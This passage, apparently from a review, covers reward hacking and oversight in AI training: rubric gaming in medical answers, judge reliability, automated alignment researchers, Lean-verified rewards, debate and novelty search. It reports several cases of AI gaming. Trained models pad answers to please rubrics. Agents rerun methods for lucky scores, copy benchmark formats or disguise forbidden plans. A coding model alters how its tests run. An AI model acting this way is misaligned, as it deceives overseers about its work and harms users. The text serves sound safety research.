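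Even a judge that applies a rubric correctly can't make up for what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with gpt-oss-120b, the three strong models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they graded with the rubric. Without it, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 per cent. They found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something. Listing facts that an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead.

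*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up weighted criteria. Suppose a rubric has one essential criterion worth 1.0 and five optional ones worth 0.3 each. A reply that meets only the essential criterion scores 1.0/2.5 = 0.40, while one that meets only the five optional ones scores 1.5/2.5 = 0.60. A model can easily add advice to drink water, but recognising an emergency takes medical reasoning, so training favours adding the advice.

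Before any training, the researchers detected this incentive by editing the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase could change it.

When Qwen3-4B was then trained on such rubrics, its score on the kind of rubric used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on separate criteria, which physicians had written to test whether a reply makes the right decision for the patient, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the reply shouldn't bury the referral in text. Cutting the answers by 42 per cent didn't restore the score, so their length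 was more a symptom of the problem than its cause.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into a few groups and gives credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it. In the example with six criteria, the essential one could share a group with two optional ones, while the other three form a second group. The reply that misses the essential criterion would then drop from 0.60 to 0.36, and a reply that completes only the first group would earn 0.64. Each group also has a condition that makes the reply fail it, such as delaying urgent care. Training this way raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 36.8 without reducing coverage of the rubric, but the untrained model still scored far higher, at 54.1.

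Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered only a third of the loss, so Mahmoud and colleagues may still be right that important criteria were missing. The harm also depends on the subject. Two judge models that saw no rubric both preferred the untrained model's answers in medicine but the trained model's in writing. Every grader in these comparisons was a language model, so the comparisons would not reveal errors that the graders share.

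Other defences act at different stages. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at every step, so that the model can't learn to satisfy one fixed list. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to decide when to stop training without using a judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then compared the probabilities it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model absorbs what the rubric asks for. In all four main runs, it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the peak in the three strong judges' scores.

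### Judging where nobody has the answers

All these methods depend on the judge, and judges have faults that have nothing to do with training. Many models change their choice between two candidates when the order is reversed. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) therefore asks each question in both orders and gives credit only if the model is right both times. Under that rule, a model that always picks the first candidate scores zero, and one that picks at random scores 25 per cent on average.

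It is harder to tell whether a judge is right when there is no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied this problem using proposals for AI safety research, which people judge from experience and often disagree about. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers rose from 53 to 68 per cent after discussion and after dropping judgements that the researchers did not feel strongly about. Baig and colleagues then kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. For these, they estimate that another researcher would agree about which proposal was better 77 per cent of the time.

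The choices of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60 per cent of the pairs, or about 55 pairs, compared with 46 expected from guessing. The margin of error is about plus or minus ten percentage points. Almost all the models' results were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Fable 5 did better, at 69 per cent, on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, the models' choices seemed to depend too much on how closely each proposal addressed it.

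Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. Baig and colleagues caution that with so few pairs it is difficult to say which models judge better.

A low score on this test doesn't prove that a model has bad judgement, because the labels record which proposals researchers liked, and nobody carried out the proposals. A commenter on the blog version of *TASTE* also objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion.

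Experiments with known results give a firmer standard. *rTaste* (2026) had research agents read a new paper, propose five cheap experiments and predict the results. Their forecasts beat a simple base rate. But when the agents chose the best of their five proposals, there was no evidence that their choice was better than the first one they wrote.

### Research that a benchmark can score

AI systems do much better at safety research when a program can measure success. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents a small open model with a known fault, such as sycophancy or deception. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, received scores on several benchmarks and tried again.

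Each benchmark's score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that the method had closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which is a root of their product. Fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.53 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent couldn't make up for failure on one benchmark with success on others, the way a chatbot can across criteria in a weighted rubric.

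The top methods reduced all ten faults, including on a benchmark the agents never saw. Human researchers supplied ideas for seven of the faults, and on each of these the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The 28 researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it included some luck.

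The benchmarks also missed some damage. Each method had to pass a check for harm to the model's general abilities, but the check could detect only drops of about 11 to 13 percentage points or more. All ten reported methods passed, even though every one lowered the model's scores on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods for cheating. In 26 of them, an agent had rerun the same method hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents copied a benchmark's format into their training data or disguised a forbidden plan. Only one of the flagged methods ranked in the top three for its fault, and it was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked.

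### Tests and proofs

Flattery has no effect on an automated check, but the check covers only what someone thought to specify. Suppose the only test of a sorting program is whether it turns 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3. A program that always returns 1, 2, 3 passes without sorting anything. More tests, with inputs the model can't predict, would catch this, but they wouldn't show whether the code is secure or easy to maintain, or whether the user needed a sorting program.

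An agent that can edit files can also tamper with the checks on its work. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues class rewriting tests and interfering with logs as attacks on the environment, because the agent changes how people observe its work. The coding model that added a file to change how its tests ran is an example. A developer can put the tests out of the agent's reach, as Chen, Wen and Kirchner did by having the operating system isolate their hidden benchmarks.

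In mathematics, rubrics can help catch lucky guesses that a check on the final answer would miss. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise unsound steps that a right-or-wrong reward would accept. Formal proofs written in a language such as Lean allow a stricter check, because a computer can verify every step.

The main fault of majority-vote rewards is that they reward popular mistakes. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to fix this. Other software takes the model's most common answer to a problem, translates the claim that it is correct into Lean, and searches for a proof. If Lean accepts a proof, the replies with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. Because only the most common answer is checked, each problem needs just one verification.

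Often the search finds no proof. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original fault, and giving every reply the same reward would teach the model nothing. JURY-RL instead penalises the majority answer and compares the remaining replies with each other. Let α be the share of replies that gave the majority answer. For each other reply, let z be the fraction of the remaining minority replies that agree with it, and let z̄ be the average of z over the minority. The rewards are

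majority reply: −cα + cα²

minority reply: α(z − z̄) + cα²

where c sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose five of eight replies say 36, two say 42 and one says 40. With c at 1, each 36 earns −0.23, each 42 earns 0.49 and the 40 earns 0.18. The rewards add up to zero, and the larger the unproved majority, the stronger the push among the other answers.

JURY-RL did better on mathematical benchmarks than other methods that use no answer key, across three models. Its single-attempt accuracy was about the same as that of training on true answers, and its solutions were more varied.

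The fallback is risky because a missing proof doesn't mean the answer is wrong. The translation or the search may have failed. If 36 was correct in the example, the model has learned to avoid a correct answer. A faulty translation can also make a wrong answer provable. In Lean, for instance, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative. Lean verifies the proof of the translated statement, but someone still has to check that the statement means the same as the question.

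### Debate

Most questions people ask a chatbot can't be stated formally. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate for these questions. Two models give competing answers and take turns arguing for them. A judge, who may know much less than the models, picks the winner, which gets the reward.

Suppose two models debate whether a 200-page lease allows the landlord to raise the rent. One answers no. The other answers yes and quotes clause 14. The judge can now settle the question by reading that clause and any exceptions the first model points to. A model arguing alone could have left clause 14 out.

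Debate assumes that defending a false claim is harder than exposing it. Irving and colleagues support this with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time who hears from one expert can check answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct "yes" has a short proof. With two perfect opponents, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is thought to be a much larger class and includes finding the winner in many board games. The judge only has to follow one line of play, because each debater shows where the other's plan fails.

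In the first test, the judge was a simple image classifier that had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. Its accuracy was 59.4 per cent with random pixels and 88.9 per cent when two debaters took turns choosing them.

Early results with people were mixed. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a text they had little time to read. Later experiments used longer exchanges. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read in full. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate and 74 per cent after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

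In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, up from 60 per cent without help, and weaker models acting as judges reached 76 per cent, up from 48. Training the debaters to be more persuasive made the judges more accurate. By contrast, when a single model learned to argue for its answers, people accepted more of its mistakes.

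In both experiments the judges lacked information that the debaters had, and a program confirmed that the debaters' quotations were genuine. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker models as judges. Judges did better with debate than with a single adviser who was assigned a side at random. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed on tasks such as maths and logic, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. The evidence that debate helps judges is therefore good for finding facts in a hidden document and much weaker for difficult reasoning.

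Some arguments also make a false claim hard to expose. Barnes and Christiano (2020) called these obfuscated arguments. For example, a debater presents a hundred-step proof with one wrong step, and nobody, including the debater, can tell which step it is. The opponent may know that the conclusion is false but has only a 1 per cent chance of picking the wrong step at random. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) designed a form of debate that avoids this problem if the argument's conclusion doesn't depend on tiny errors in the estimated probabilities of its steps.

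Even a perfect opponent has to convince the judge. If the judge prefers flattering answers, pointing out the flattery may not be enough to win, and both debaters will learn to flatter.

### Searching for novelty

Every method so far is an attempt to measure success better. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, asked what happens when a search ignores progress towards the goal. They worked in evolutionary computing, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, selects some and copies them with small random changes. Selection normally uses a fitness measure, a rule that scores each candidate by how well it meets the goal.

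Their test used a simulated robot in a maze. The obvious fitness measure, how close the robot ends up to the exit, can mislead the search. Robots can score well by entering a dead end that runs right up beside the exit, where they get stuck. If the correct route first leads away from the exit, robots that start along it score badly and die out.

Novelty search replaces fitness with a measure of how unusual the robot's behaviour is:

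1. Run every robot and record where it stops.
2. Compare that place with where other robots in the population stopped, and with an archive of unusual stopping places from earlier generations.
3. Breed the next generation from the robots with the most unusual stopping places.
4. Add new places to the archive if they are unusual enough, and repeat until a robot reaches the exit.

The novelty of a behaviour x is its average distance from its k nearest neighbours:

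novelty(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ) / k

If a robot's three nearest neighbours stopped 1, 2 and 3 units away, its novelty with k = 3 is 2. A robot that stops in an unexplored corridor, 10, 12 and 14 units from its nearest neighbours, scores 12 and is more likely to have offspring. Once the dead end is full of robots, stopping there gets a low score, so the search shifts to other places.

On a moderately difficult maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, while searching by distance needed about 56,000. On a harder maze, novelty search found the exit in 39 of 40 runs. Searching by distance succeeded in three, no better than selecting robots at random, which succeeded in four.

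The maze suited novelty search because it was enclosed and had a limited number of places where a robot could stop. When Lehman and Stanley opened the outer wall, robots could be novel by wandering further away, and novelty search rarely found the exit. It still needed a person to define success, because otherwise the program couldn't have detected that a robot had solved the maze.

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley's group launched in 2007, dropped even that requirement. Visitors picked the abstract images they liked, and the program bred variations from them. Anyone could publish an image for others to continue from. Over many generations, this produced recognisable faces, animals and vehicles. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman describe how an alien's face evolved into a car, with its eyes becoming the wheels, though nobody looking for a car would have started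 from the alien.

Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to re-evolve images that Picbreeder users had bred, this time by rewarding similarity to the finished picture. This usually failed for the more elaborate images, because the intermediate steps had looked nothing like the result. The comparison is slightly biased against using objectives, since the targets were the successes among many attempts, and no user had needed to produce any particular image. A developer who needs a chatbot to give sound medical advice does need a particular result and can't accept a different one instead.

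Measures of novelty and interest are also proxies. Lehman and Stanley had to define a robot's behaviour, and they chose its final position. If they had recorded every movement of its wheels, a robot that jittered differently in the same corner would have counted as new. A similar measure applied to a chatbot could reward gibberish, which is easy to vary endlessly. On Picbreeder, visitors' taste rather than a formula kept the search away from visual noise, so the results also reflected the visitors' biases.

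Language models can now substitute for that taste. In *OMNI* (2023), Zhang, Lehman, Stanley and Clune used one to choose tasks that people would find interesting for an agent to learn next. This again raises the problem of how good the judge is. Chen, Wen and Kirchner similarly accepted only those methods from their automated researchers that a language model rated as sufficiently novel. The winning methods' novelty scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, well above the scores of the human researchers' ideas. In a separate audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.
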